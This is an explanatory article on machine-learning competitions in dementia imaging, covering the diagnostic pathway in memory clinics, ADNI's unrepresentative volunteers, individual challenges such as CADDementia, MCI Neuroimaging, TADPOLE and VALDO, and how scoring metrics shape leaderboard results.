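# Machine-learning competitions in dementia imaging and the gap between benchmark scores and clinical use

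## What is a grand challenge, and what does a memory clinic need to know?

Dementia is an acquired loss of memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with everyday life. More than 57 million people had it in 2021. *New landscape of the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (Frisoni, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 60 to 70% of cases to Alzheimer's disease, alone or mixed with other brain diseases. In Alzheimer's disease, two proteins, β-amyloid and tau, form clumps in the brain, and brain tissue wastes away. Because this loss shows on an MRI scan, many research groups have written programs that try to recognise the disease, or forecast its course, from scans and other measurements.

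A grand challenge is an open competition in which teams solve the same task on shared data and the organisers score every entry in the same way. Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia*, found seven on dementia, held between 2012 and 2019. How useful a high ranking is to a doctor depends on what the doctor needs to know.

### One patient's way through the clinic

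A 71-year-old retired teacher might come to a memory clinic because her daughter has noticed her asking the same question twice in an hour. *European intersocietal recommendations for the biomarker-based diagnosis of neurocognitive disorders* (Frisoni, Festari and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the clinic should do for her. At the first visit, the doctor takes her medical, family and social history, examines her, gives her a short cognitive test and asks how she copes at home. The doctor also considers the daughter's account. Some patients go no further in the diagnostic process because a psychiatric illness, another disease or a medicine explains their complaint. Others have subjective cognitive decline, which means they feel their memory or thinking is getting worse but score normally on tests.

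If the doctor suspects something more, the next step is blood tests (thyroid hormone, vitamin B12, folate), a longer set of neuropsychological tests and a brain scan. The scan is an MRI, or a CT where MRI is impossible. The doctor first uses it to rule out causes such as a tumour or a treatable build-up of fluid, and to check for damage from diseased blood vessels. The doctor then looks at which parts of the brain have shrunk, and whether the pattern suggests a particular disease.

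The next step is choosing molecular tests. A laboratory can measure amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, which a doctor draws through a needle in the lower back. A PET scan with a radioactive tracer can show amyloid plaques directly. The European experts strongly recommend such tests for people under 70, leave them to individual judgement between 70 and 85, and do not recommend them above 85, so the teacher might not get one. Several companies also sell blood tests for p-tau217, a form of tau, though not yet in every country.

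The 2025 review by Frisoni and colleagues puts the accuracy of a purely clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease at 60 to 70%, against 90 to 95% with molecular tests. Many patients still get their diagnosis without a molecular test. That is changing because two drugs that slow the decline, lecanemab and donanemab, work by clearing amyloid, and doctors have to confirm that a patient has amyloid before starting treatment.

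### What the scan shows, and why the middle class is hard

Most machine-learning programs for dementia use a T1-weighted MRI scan, a three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy with detail down to about a millimetre. White matter looks bright on it, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that is needed to form new memories, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain, widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks.

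Programs usually have to sort people into three classes. Cognitively normal people have no measurable impairment, people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have declined measurably but still live independently, and people with AD have dementia that doctors attribute to Alzheimer's disease. *Disease progression modeling of Alzheimer's disease* gives average brain volumes for 1,021 research volunteers, all with amyloid in the brain. The figure after each average is the standard deviation, the typical spread around it.

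| | Cognitively normal | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 260 | 510 | 251 |
| Hippocampus (mm³) | 7,448 ± 880 | 6,718 ± 1,074 | 5,864 ± 1,038 |
| Ventricles (mm³) | 36,877 ± 20,207 | 42,183 ± 23,270 | 49,931 ± 24,148 |

The averages differ in the expected direction, but the groups overlap heavily. A hippocampus of 6,718 cubic millimetres is exactly average for MCI, and it is also within one standard deviation of the average for both the normal and dementia groups. Ventricle volume separates the groups even less well, because the difference between the normal and dementia averages is smaller than the ordinary variation among healthy people.

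MCI has other problems as a class. The distinction between MCI and dementia depends on how well a person manages daily life, such as whether the teacher can still handle her own money, and a scan does not show that directly. The label also covers people with different diseases, or with none that gets worse. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one large research study, about 45% of the volunteers with MCI had no amyloid build-up on PET scans. About 25% of those with mild dementia had none either, even though expert centres had made the diagnoses.

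In most studies, 10 to 15% of people with MCI develop dementia each year. Researchers call them converters, and *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD* found that converters' scans already resembled those of the AD group up to a year before the diagnosis changed. An MCI class therefore contains some people whose brains look like those of people with AD and others whose condition will stay stable for years, and a program has to give all of them the same label.

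### Four questions a program could answer

Bron and colleagues sort the clinical uses of such programs into four questions, which follow the course of the disease.

Screening is the search for people at risk among those without complaints. Alzheimer's disease develops for about 20 years before symptoms appear, which leaves a long time to detect it. One approach is to estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. A brain that looks much older than the person's actual age is a warning sign. In 2021 the reviewers saw no clinical reason to screen whole populations, because doctors had nothing to offer the people they would find. They thought screening was more useful for recruiting people into drug trials. The drugs approved since then are for people who already have symptoms, so most of that argument still holds.

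The second question is about current status. The teacher came to find out whether she has a cognitive impairment and, if so, what is causing it. Prediction means estimating whether and how soon complaints or MCI will turn into dementia, which matters for planning care. Monitoring starts after the diagnosis, when the doctor wants to know how fast the disease is progressing and whether any treatment is working.

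New drugs have changed what a memory clinic needs to know. A doctor considering lecanemab needs to know whether the patient has amyloid in the brain. Shrinkage on a T1-weighted scan cannot show this, because other brain diseases cause similar shrinkage. Even if a program sorted every scan into the correct one of the three classes, the patient would still need a molecular test before treatment. The program could help with earlier steps, for instance by detecting a pattern of shrinkage that a busy radiologist had missed.

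### How a competition works

Researchers wanted competitions because each group tested its own program on its own data and chose its own scores, so they could not compare results. In *3D Segmentation in the Clinic*, van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner (2007) quote a computer scientist who complained in 1986 of "a dearth of good evaluations and comparisons", and they found the complaint still familiar two decades later. Small data sets made the problem worse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neuroradiology*, Wagner, Tilmans and colleagues (2023) point out that single hospitals often tune programs to their own small data sets, and they cite a systematic review in which the vast majority of published deep-learning programs did worse on data from elsewhere.

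Van Ginneken and his co-organisers ran their competition on 29 October 2007 as a workshop at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. Teams had to outline the liver on CT scans or the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, on MRI. Competitions and shared data sets already existed in medicine and other fields, but this workshop gave the format the name "grand challenge" in medical imaging. Forty-four teams signed up at short notice. By 2023 the main website for such contests listed 315, according to *The state-of-the-art 3D anisotropic intracranial hemorrhage segmentation on non-contrast head CT* (2023).

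The steps have stayed much the same:

1. The organisers set a task, such as sorting scans into cognitively normal, MCI and AD.
2. They release training data, which come with the answers, so that teams can build and tune their programs. The seven dementia competitions supplied data on anything from 30 to 2,640 people, and four of them let teams add data of their own.
3. They keep back the answers for a separate group of people, the hidden test set. Teams usually download the test scans and send in predictions. In some competitions they send in the packaged program instead (a container submission), and the organisers run it on scans that the team never sees.
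4. Each test case needs an answer that counts as correct, the reference standard. Only an autopsy can establish the cause of a dementia for certain, and few data sets include one. CADDementia, a 2014 competition on diagnosis from MRI, therefore used the consensus of a clinical team, and its organisers accept that some of those diagnoses may be wrong.
5. A metric turns the match between predictions and answers into a number. The 2007 organisers averaged five measures into one score out of 100, and fixed the scale so that a typical human's outline of a liver would earn 75.
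6. The organisers rank the entries on a leaderboard. Some run a public leaderboard on part of the data during the contest, and base the final ranking on data that they have held back until the end.
7. There may be a prize. In 2007 sponsors put up cash, for fully automatic programs only.
8. Most organisers then publish a paper that compares the methods, which is where other researchers can find out what the better entries had in common.

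Even when the answers are hidden, a team that has the test scans for weeks can fit its program to them without meaning to. For that reason, the 2007 organisers made a second test set, released it only on the day of the workshop, and gave teams three hours to return their results.

### Insight and deployment

Two competitions can follow all these steps and still support different conclusions. In *A Framework for Challenge Design*, Mendrik and Aylward (2019) distinguish competitions by whether their results are meant to hold for patients outside the test set.

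A deployment challenge is meant to find a program that solves the problem. For the teacher's clinic, the organisers would first have to define the population, for example everyone whom a family doctor refers with memory complaints. They would then draw a large random sample from it, including the variety of scanners and other illnesses, and choose a metric that reflects what the clinic needs. Finally, they would test whether any program is good enough, and they might find that none is.

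An insight challenge is meant to teach researchers which kinds of method work and why. Its organisers may use whatever data they have, or deliberately pick unusual cases. Mendrik and Aylward treat its leaderboard as a rough estimate of relative performance, which needs further analysis before anyone learns much from it. They value both types of challenge. Problems arise when organisers design a competition as one type but want it to achieve the goals of the other.

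Bron and colleagues judge that all seven dementia competitions were insight challenges and add that most of the methods in them are not in clinical use. Clinical use means routine use on patients outside a study, with the program's output reaching the patient's doctor. Reading thousands of archived hospital scans for a paper does not count, and neither does regulatory clearance if no clinic runs the program.

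### The volunteers behind the programs

Most dementia programs are trained on data from a single study, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Bron and colleagues report that 60 to 90% of published articles on machine learning in Alzheimer's disease use ADNI data. The study began in 2004, shares its data with researchers around the world, and now runs at more than 60 centres in the United States and Canada, according to its website. By 2024 it had enrolled 2,482 people, among them 913 who were cognitively normal, 1,132 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 421 with dementia.

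ADNI assigns those classes by rule. In its first phase, both normal and MCI volunteers had to score between 24 and 30 on a 30-point cognitive test, and volunteers with dementia between 20 and 26. The MCI group differed from the normal group in having a memory complaint, poor delayed recall of a short story and a slightly raised score on a dementia rating scale. ADNI also standardizes its scans. *Design and validation of the ADNI MR protocol* (2024) describes a set of nine MRI sequences and an effort to keep the images consistent over two decades while the scanners changed.

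ADNI's volunteers are not typical of the patients a memory clinic sees, because its founders wanted people who resembled the placebo groups of drug trials. *Ferritin levels in the cerebrospinal fluid predict Alzheimer's disease outcomes* lists the entry rules for the first phase, which required good general health, low scores for depression and for signs of vascular disease, and a partner who was in touch with the volunteer for ten hours a week. Volunteers so far have averaged 16 years of education, and 88% are White. In *Increasing participant diversity in AD research*, Weiner, Veitch and colleagues (2023) regard this as a limit on how far ADNI's results apply, and plan to recruit 50 to 60% of new participants in the current phase from under-represented groups.

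Memory-clinic patients often have other illnesses. Among the 311 patients in *Enhancing diagnostic precision in Alzheimer's disease*, 51% had a cardiovascular condition and 58% had depression or anxiety. Only 18% had none of the additional illnesses the researchers looked for. The patients were 59 on average, which is young for a memory clinic, so an older group would probably have more physical illness.

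Sund, Seppänen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world brain imaging in a population‐based cohort enables accurate markers for dementia*, compared routine hospital scans of women from the region around Kuopio in Finland with scans of 916 White women in ADNI. They discarded about one in six of the hospital scans because of movement, poor coverage or the wrong type of image, which left 2,434. They measured both sets with the same software and adjusted for age, head size and scanner. In ADNI, the hippocampus was 1.43 standard deviations smaller in women with dementia than in women without complaints, while in Kuopio the difference was 1.01. Between MCI and dementia, the difference was 0.82 in ADNI and 0.42 in Kuopio. A program trained on ADNI to separate MCI from dementia therefore learns from groups whose hippocampus sizes differ about twice as much as those in the hospital archive.

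Some of that may come from the labels. The Finnish groups rest on diagnostic codes in health registers, and it is unclear how consistently, or how late in the illness, doctors used the code for MCI. If they reserved it for women who were already fairly ill, the Kuopio MCI group would be closer to dementia and further from normal than ADNI's. The difference in total grey matter between women without complaints and women with MCI is consistent with this, at 0.59 standard deviations in Kuopio and only 0.26 in ADNI.

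## Which dementia competitions have been held, and what did each one test?

MIRIAD, the first dementia competition, began in 2012. Nine teams measured how fast the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Three competitions followed in 2014. In the Alzheimer's Disease Big Data DREAM Challenge, teams estimated and forecast scores on a cognitive test, and tried to detect amyloid from people's genes. In CADDementia, they made diagnoses from brain scans, and in the Machine Learning Challenge, they predicted quantities that the organisers had not identified. In MCI Neuroimaging and TADPOLE, both from 2017, teams forecast who would decline. The Predictive Analytics Competition of 2019 had the most teams, 79, and they estimated the ages of healthy people from their scans.

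Since then, organisers have turned to other kinds of image. AI4AD (2021) and Beyond FA, whose results came out in October 2026, used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water in the brain's white matter. VALDO (2021) focused on small lesions caused by diseased blood vessels.

The table's figures for the first seven competitions come from Bron and colleagues. The VALDO figures come from *Where is VALDO?* (Sudre, Van Wijnen and colleagues, 2022), and the AI4AD and Beyond FA figures come from *Contrastive learning and advanced bundle metrics outperform fractional anisotropy* (McMaster, Newlin and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the source gives no figure. The MMSE is the 30-point cognitive test that ADNI uses when it assigns its classes, and the ADAS-Cog13 is a longer test.

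| Year | Competition | Task | Input | People, training / test | Source of test data | Teams | Main metric | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | MIRIAD | Measure brain volumes and shrinkage | Repeated MRI | 69 / the same 69 | One centre | 9 | Size of drug trial needed to detect 25% slower shrinkage | Boundary shift integral (whole brain); image registration with flux analysis (ventricles, hippocampus) |
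| 2014 | DREAM | (1) Forecast MMSE; (2) detect amyloid in normal people; (3) estimate current MMSE | Genetic and clinical data (1, 2); MRI (3) | 767, 176, 628 / 1,762, 257, 182 | ROS/MAP (1, 2) and AddNeuroMed (3) studies | 32 | Correlation (1, 3); balanced accuracy, AUC (2) | Gaussian process regression (1, 3); nobody (2) |
| 2014 | CADDementia | Sort into normal, MCI, AD | MRI | 30 / 354 | Three hospitals, Netherlands and Portugal | 15 | Accuracy | Linear discriminant analysis, 63.0% |
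| 2014 | Machine Learning Challenge | Estimate age and other undisclosed traits | Preprocessed MRI | 315 in all | OASIS, a public scan collection | 12 | Root-mean-square error | – |
| 2017 | MCI Neuroimaging | Sort into normal, stable MCI, converter, AD | MRI measurements, age, sex, MMSE | 240 / 160 | ADNI | 19 | Accuracy | Random forests, 61.9% |
| 2017 | TADPOLE | Forecast diagnosis, ADAS-Cog13 and ventricle volume | MRI, PET, spinal fluid, cognitive tests | 1,737 / 219 | ADNI | 33 | MAUC (diagnosis); mean absolute error (others) | Gradient boosting |
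| 2019 | Predictive Analytics Competition | Estimate age of healthy people | MRI | 2,640 / 660 | Collections from London and Münster | 79 | Mean absolute error | Neural networks, 2.90 years |
| 2021 | AI4AD | Sort into two or three classes | Diffusion MRI measurements | – | Several sites | – | Accuracy | – |
| 2021 | VALDO | Find and outline (1) enlarged perivascular spaces, (2) microbleeds, (3) lacunes | Several types of MRI | 40, 72, 40 / 66, 147, 66 | Population studies in London, Rotterdam and Barcelona | 12 | Average rank over several measures | Random forest (1); neural networks (2, 3) |
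| 2026 | Beyond FA | Predict age, sex and class | Diffusion MRI | 500 / – | ADNI | 9 | Mean absolute error (age); accuracy (sex, class) | Neural networks: NODDI-SMT-UNet (age); TensorCLE-SE v1 (sex, class) |

Choosing which competitions to list is partly a matter of judgement. Bron and colleagues left out competitions without brain images, such as those on recorded speech or clock drawings, and those where teams only aligned or outlined brain structures. McMaster and colleagues also describe QuantConn (2023), in which teams tried to make diffusion scans from two different protocols agree. The table omits it because the organisers tested it on people without disease.

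### The Machine Learning Challenge: labels without meanings

The twelve teams in the Machine Learning Challenge received preprocessed MRI scans with a number or a yes/no label for each person, but the organisers did not tell them what the labels meant. In one task, the numbers were the ages of healthy volunteers. The competition counts as a dementia one because of this task, since a brain that looks too old for the person's age is a warning sign. Another task was to diagnose schizophrenia.

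Teams that didn't know they were estimating age couldn't use anatomical knowledge, such as the fact that the ventricles widen as people get older. They had only their algorithms to rely on, so the contest was closer to a test of general-purpose learning methods. That made it a sensible way to compare algorithms but a poor way to find out how well anyone can estimate age from a scan, and Bron and colleagues list the missing context among the competition's weaknesses.

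The organisers also asked each team for its results from five-fold cross-validation, in which a team splits the training cases into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test. Comparing these results with the team's score on the hidden cases shows how much the team overestimated its performance. Few other organisers collected anything similar. However, the public leaderboard used all of the test data and each team could enter up to 15 times, so a team could have tried 15 versions on the cases that decided the ranking.

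No overview of the results was ever published. By the time Bron and colleagues wrote their review, the competition's website had gone offline, and they had to ask the organisers for the missing details. Some teams published descriptions of their own methods, but outsiders cannot tell what the twelve entries showed as a group.

### MCI Neuroimaging and its invented patients

MCI Neuroimaging, a Kaggle competition, used data from 400 people in ADNI, split equally among four classes: cognitively normal, AD, stable MCI and converters. Teams received the diagnoses for 240 of them. The other 160, with 40 in each class, formed the real test set, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

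The organisers ran every scan through FreeSurfer, a free program that measures brain structures, and gave teams a table of 426 measurements per person, along with age, sex and MMSE score, instead of the images. This let people without experience of brain scans take part, and it meant that differences in score came from the learning method. It also meant that teams could not try better ways of reading the scans. The table contained errors. Sørensen and Nielsen's *Ensemble support vector machine classification of dementia using structural MRI* describes a cortex listed with a mean thickness of 2,000 millimetres, which the two researchers corrected to 2.

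Including the MMSE score was odd, because ADNI's clinicians had used it to assign the classes. Sørensen and Nielsen took advantage of this by programming their entry to treat anyone scoring below 24 as certain to have AD and anyone above 26 as certain not to. It correctly identified 36 of the 40 people with AD, 28 of the 40 normal people and 17 of the 40 converters. It identified only 8 of the 40 people with stable MCI, which is worse than guessing, and labelled 16 of the 40 as normal.

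That failure fits what is known about MCI as a class. The task was also harder because whether someone is a converter depends on what happens to them later, so teams had to combine a diagnosis with a forecast, a mixture that Bron and colleagues criticise. MMSE scores did not help and may have made the results worse, because converters averaged 1.1 points lower than people with stable MCI in the training set (27.2 against 28.3), but both groups averaged 27.6 in the test set.

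ADNI shares its data with researchers, and a team could in principle have looked up the test patients' diagnoses, so the organisers hid the 160 real cases among 340 artificial ones. They generated the artificial cases with a model of the training data, according to *Random forest feature selection, fusion and ensemble strategy* (Dimitriadis, Liparas and Tsolaki, 2018). They then split the 500 cases into a public half and a private half. Between 21 December 2016 and 1 June 2017, each team could submit one entry a day and see its score on the public half. The 19 teams made 347 entries. Only the 160 real cases counted in the final ranking.

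Sørensen and Nielsen report 37.0% accuracy on the full set of 500 real and invented cases, and 55.6% on the 160 real ones. Their program therefore classified 185 cases correctly, of which 89 were real and 96 were invented. Since there were 340 invented cases, its accuracy on those was 28%. The program had learned something useful about real patients but did little better than guessing on the invented ones.

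If the real and invented patients were split proportionally, the public half had about 80 real and 170 invented ones. A team that improved its program from 55% to 60% on the real patients would get four more right, which would raise its public score by 1.6 percentage points. On the 170 invented patients, where the program is close to guessing, luck typically shifts the number of correct answers by about six either way, or 2.3 points. A real improvement could therefore easily come with a lower score, and a team that chose its settings by the leaderboard was choosing largely by chance. The organisers also used the results of the online stage to select two attempts per team for the final test.

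The effect on teams' results is unclear. Bron and colleagues say only that the final results may have been worse than they could have been. A team could ignore the leaderboard and rely on tests within the training data, but those were misleading too. Sørensen and Nielsen's internal estimate was 70.8%, about 15 points above their result on the real test cases. They suggest that more training data would have helped. Another likely reason for the gap is that the cases used for the internal estimate had also helped to choose the measurements for each part of the program.

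Two teams report third place because the ranking depended on whether the invented cases were counted. Sørensen and Nielsen report third place on the real cases. Amoroso, Diacono and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning reveals Alzheimer's disease onset in MCI subjects*, report third place among the 19 teams for a neural network that scored 38.8% on the set that mixed real and invented cases.

Dimitriadis and colleagues won by classifying 99 of the 160 people correctly (61.9%), ten more than Sørensen and Nielsen. They used random forests, which consist of many decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is built from a random sample of the people and considers a random choice of measurements at every branch. The winners trained five random forests on different selections of the measurements, such as those from the left or right half of the brain, and combined their predictions by vote.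 The organisers published neither margins of error nor an overall interpretation of the results, although a journal devoted a special issue to the individual methods. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) later merged the training and test sets and used the data from all 400 people as an ordinary research dataset.

### Seven competitions and no repeats

Bron and colleagues examined how the seven competitions held up to 2019 supported one another, and found that they barely overlapped in question, task or metric. Even competitions with similar tasks differed. Teams estimated age from MRI in both the Machine Learning Challenge and the Predictive Analytics Competition, but the data and error measures were different, and teams in the first didn't know they were predicting age. CADDementia and MCI Neuroimaging both tested diagnosis, with three classes in the first and four in the second.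 DREAM and TADPOLE both included forecasts of cognitive scores, but on different tests and from different inputs.

Because the competitions set different problems, researchers learned a little about many of them, but no competition checked another's result. Linear discriminant analysis won CADDementia, for example, but nobody ran a second contest with the same three classes and new patients to see whether the method suits the problem or just happened to suit those 354 people. The four competitions on diagnosis and prediction also all drew on ADNI, either for training or for both training and testing, so even a repeat might not have been very independent.

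Another way to check a result is to run new methods on an old test set, but that has mostly become difficult too. DREAM's organisers had not released the reference answers by 2016, so other researchers could not use the *DREAMTools* package to score new methods (Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues, 2016). CADDementia stayed open for ten years and closed in October 2024. None of the seven competitions released the entrants' programs when it ended, though researchers later collected the code of seven TADPOLE algorithms.

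### AI4AD: the same measurements for everyone

Nerve fibres in the white matter run in bundles, and water moves more easily along a bundle than across it. Diffusion MRI detects this difference. A common summary, fractional anisotropy (the FA in Beyond FA), runs from 0, where water moves equally in all directions, to 1, where it moves along a single line. Damage to the fibres changes FA.

According to McMaster and colleagues, the organisers of AI4AD saw that TADPOLE had left white matter largely unexplored. They gave teams a fixed list of white-matter pathways and diffusion measurements, and the teams supplied the classification methods. The programs were accurate at telling two classes apart but weaker at sorting people into normal, MCI and AD. Much published work shows the same pattern, and it often reports only two-way comparisons. Comparing only normal people with people with AD leaves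 out those with MCI, whom clinics are most often unsure about.

A weak result in AI4AD could have come from poor classifiers or from measurements that contained too little information. Every team had the same measurements, so the competition could compare classifiers but could not determine which was responsible. In the later Beyond FA competition, teams chose the measurements and the organisers supplied one standard classifier. Three-way classification was still hard, with results similar to AI4AD's, which makes it less likely that the choice of classifier was the main problem.

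### VALDO: finding very small lesions

Small vessel disease, the deterioration of the brain's smallest blood vessels, raises the risk of stroke and dementia. It leaves large bright patches on scans, which software already measures fairly well, and small marks that people find tedious to count and often disagree about. The VALDO competition covered three types of small mark. Enlarged perivascular spaces are thin fluid-filled channels around vessels, up to 3 millimetres across. Microbleeds appear as dark spots, usually 2 to 5 millimetres across. Lacunes are small cavities presumed to have a vascular cause.

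The scans came from population studies in London, Rotterdam and Barcelona. The Barcelona study recruited middle-aged and older people, most of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. The organisers chose people with more lesions than average. None of the studies recruited memory-clinic patients, though the organisers hoped the methods would eventually work for such patients.

VALDO had teams submit their programs as containers, as Bron and colleagues recommended for dementia competitions in their review. Before the final round, teams could try a program on five extra scans and get private feedback, but there was no public leaderboard to tune against. People requested the training data 353 times, but only 12 teams submitted a final program.

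The main measure of detection was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a program misses lesions and when it marks ones that are not there. The winning team for microbleeds, MixMicrobleedNet, had a median of 68. The best medians for perivascular spaces and lacunes were 39 and 29. The human raters did not agree well either. When Sudre and colleagues scored one rater's marks against another's, they got about 20 for perivascular spaces in the London scans and 48 to 56 for lacunes. A low score for perivascular spaces may therefore reflect problems with the reference standard as much as with the programs. The programs were clearly worse than people at detecting lacunes.

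The programs did best on the Rotterdam scans, which had the finest detail and, for microbleeds and lacunes, the most training cases. The microbleed winner's median F1 was 78 in Rotterdam, 67 in Barcelona and 52 in London, even though all three cities had supplied training data.

The organisers then tested whether the programs could tell if a scan contained any microbleeds, which is closer to the question a doctor asks. The best program had a balanced accuracy of 87%, and the worst was below the 50% that guessing would give. For lacunes, five of the six programs scored close to 50% because they found a lacune in almost every scan, including scans with none. Only TeamTea's program could recognise scans without lacunes, and its balanced accuracy was 78%.

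In the lacune task, TeamTea came first or joint first on all four measures of detection and outlining. But for this task the organisers added two measures of how well a program estimated its own uncertainty, and TeamTea had submitted no uncertainty estimates. The winner was Dawai, whose program was one of the five that marked lacunes nearly everywhere. Sudre and colleagues concluded that the lacune programs were not good enough for research or the clinic. They thought the other two kinds of program could be useful in population studies, where errors partly cancel out, but were too inconsistent from one person to the next for diagnosis.

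### What the winners had in common

Bron and colleagues reviewed the seven earlier competitions and found that winners generally took particular care over preprocessing (cleaning and standardising the data before training) and combined many kinds of input. The CADDementia winner, for example, combined the volume, thickness, shape and intensity of brain regions. Extra training data and training first on another data set also helped. The winners' methods otherwise had little in common.

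This is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from descriptions of the winning entries, and losing teams may have been just as careful with their data. Bron and colleagues point out that no competition had enough entries, or the right design, for a statistical analysis of which choices raised the score. VALDO offers a slightly better comparison. Four teams in its microbleed task described using the same ready-made neural network, nnU-Net. Two took first and second place, and the other two finished well behind. The organisers suggest that the differences came from the input images, whether the network worked in two or three dimensions, and how much of the training data each team used (the winner used all of it).

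Combining several models also worked well for the winners of MCI Neuroimaging and the Predictive Analytics Competition. The third-placed entry in the 2019 contest, described in *Ensemble learning of convolutional neural network, support vector machine*, combined seven algorithms and had an average error of 3.33 years, compared with the winner's 2.90.

The clearest change is the move to neural networks. In 2014, only one CADDementia team used one, and it ranked fairly low. In 2019, neural networks dominated the Predictive Analytics Competition. Better networks partly explain this, but the amount of data probably mattered as much. CADDementia's organisers supplied 30 labelled scans, while the 2019 organisers supplied 2,640, and the 2019 winners had also first trained their networks on UK Biobank, a very large British health study.

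In the 2021 VALDO challenge, eleven of the twelve teams used neural networks. The twelfth, TheGPU, used a random forest and won the task on perivascular spaces. Sudre and colleagues think the random forest may have done well because these spaces have a fairly regular shape and brightness, which a simpler method can describe. The same team's random forest came eighth of nine on microbleeds.

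## What does a leaderboard reward?

Teams tune their programs to the measure that decides the ranking. The same predictions can come first by one measure and tenth by another, so readers of a leaderboard need to know how the scores are calculated.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of cases classified correctly. CADDementia and MCI Neuroimaging ranked teams by accuracy, which was reasonable because their classes were about equal in size, though classes are rarely that balanced in a clinic.

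Suppose a program for detecting Alzheimer's disease flags 85% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of people who don't (its specificity). The table shows its results for 2,000 people in each of three places that differ only in prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

| | 50% prevalence | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 600 | 100 |
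| Correctly flagged | 850 | 510 | 85 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 210 | 285 |
| Correctly cleared | 850 | 1,190 | 1,615 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 85% | 71% | 23% |
| Accuracy of a program that clears everyone | 50% | 70% | 95% |

The accuracy stays the same, but at 5% prevalence more than three in four positive results are wrong, because so many healthy people take the test that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are true cases. A person who tests negative, however, has a 99% chance of not having the disease. The last row shows why accuracy is a poor target when one class is rare, since a team could reach 95% with a program that labels everyone healthy.

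### Balanced accuracy

TADPOLE, the forecasting competition of 2017, had unequal classes. At follow-up, its test set contained 94 cognitively normal people, 90 with MCI and 29 with AD. One of its measures was therefore balanced accuracy, which Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2018), in *TADPOLE Challenge*, compute one class at a time:

Balanced accuracy for a class = ½ × (share of the class that the program put in it + share of everyone else that it kept out)

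Overall balanced accuracy is the average over the three classes. A program that classifies every normal person and everyone with MCI correctly, but labels all 29 people with AD as MCI, has a plain accuracy of 184 out of 213, or 86%. Its balanced accuracy is 100% for the normal class, 88% for MCI and 50% for AD, which averages 79%.

Many researchers use a simpler version that averages only the share of each class the program got right, which gives the same program 67%. A program that labels everyone normal scores 50% under TADPOLE's formula and 33% under the simpler one. Two papers that both report "balanced accuracy" on three classes may therefore be using different formulas.

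To score well on balanced accuracy, a team has to assign the rare label freely. If 10% of a two-class test set is ill, the best tactic is to label as ill anyone whose estimated probability of disease is above 10%. A person with a 20% chance of disease is then labelled ill, although four out of five such people are well. Balanced accuracy also does not reflect the program's confidence, because each person goes into the class with the highest probability. A program that gives AD a 34% probability gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%.

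### AUC and MAUC

The AUC uses the probabilities themselves, or at least their order. It is the chance that the program gives a random person with the disease a higher probability than a random person without it. To calculate it, the organisers put everyone in order of probability, from lowest to highest, and add up the positions (ranks) of the people with the disease:

AUC = (S − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) ÷ (n₁ × n₂)

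Here S is the sum of those ranks, n₁ is the number of people with the disease and n₂ the number without. Suppose a program gives three patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy people 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The patients have ranks 7, 6 and 4, so S is 17 and the AUC is (17 − 6) ÷ 12, or 0.92. The program correctly orders eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, all except the patient at 0.4 and the healthy person at 0.5.

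A team that submits yes/no answers loses some of this information. If the program above answers "yes" for scores of 0.5 or higher, it flags two of the three patients and one of the four healthy people. Many pairs are now tied, and because each tie counts as half, the AUC falls to 0.71.

The organisers score the three-class predictions with the multiclass AUC (MAUC). For each pair of classes, they calculate the AUC twice, ranking people once by their predicted probability of belonging to one class and once by their predicted probability of belonging to the other, and average the results. The two AUCs can differ because some of the probability is assigned to the third class. The MAUC is the average over the three pairs: normal against MCI, MCI against AD, and normal against AD.

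The MAUC can hide a program's weakness on the harder pairs because it also includes normal against AD, which is usually the easy one. A program with an AUC of 0.99 on that pair and 0.85 on each of the other two has an MAUC of 0.90, but the two lower scores are on the distinctions that doctors also find hard.

### Mean absolute error

For predictions that are numbers, such as an age, a test score or a brain volume, the usual measure is the mean absolute error. The organisers subtract each prediction from the measured value, ignore the sign, and average:

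Mean absolute error = sum of |predicted − measured| ÷ number of predictions

When a leaderboard ranks teams by mean absolute error, the average size of their misses, a team's best forecast is the median of the outcomes it thinks possible, weighted by their probability. That can mean predicting no change for a patient with a substantial risk of getting much worse. If a patient has a 70% chance of staying at 15 points on a cognitive test and a 30% chance of worsening to 30, a forecast of 15 will be wrong by 4.5 points on average, while a forecast of 19.5, the mean outcome, will be wrong by 6.3.

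The best forecast depends on the measure. The Machine Learning Challenge used the root-mean-square error, which squares each error before averaging, so large mistakes count for more. Under that rule 19.5 would be the better forecast. DREAM ranked forecasts of test scores by correlation, which measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the actual scores, so a team whose predictions were all ten points too high could still get a perfect result.

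### TADPOLE's two measures of confidence

For both the ADAS-Cog13 and ventricle volume, TADPOLE's teams had to submit a best guess and a 50% confidence interval, a range they expected to contain the true value half of the time. Marinescu and colleagues chose 50% over the usual 95% because about as many measurements then fall inside the interval as outside, which makes the check less noisy.

The weighted error score gives more weight to the predictions a team was surer of. Each weight C is 1 divided by the width of the interval:

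Weighted error score = sum of (C × |predicted − measured|) ÷ sum of C

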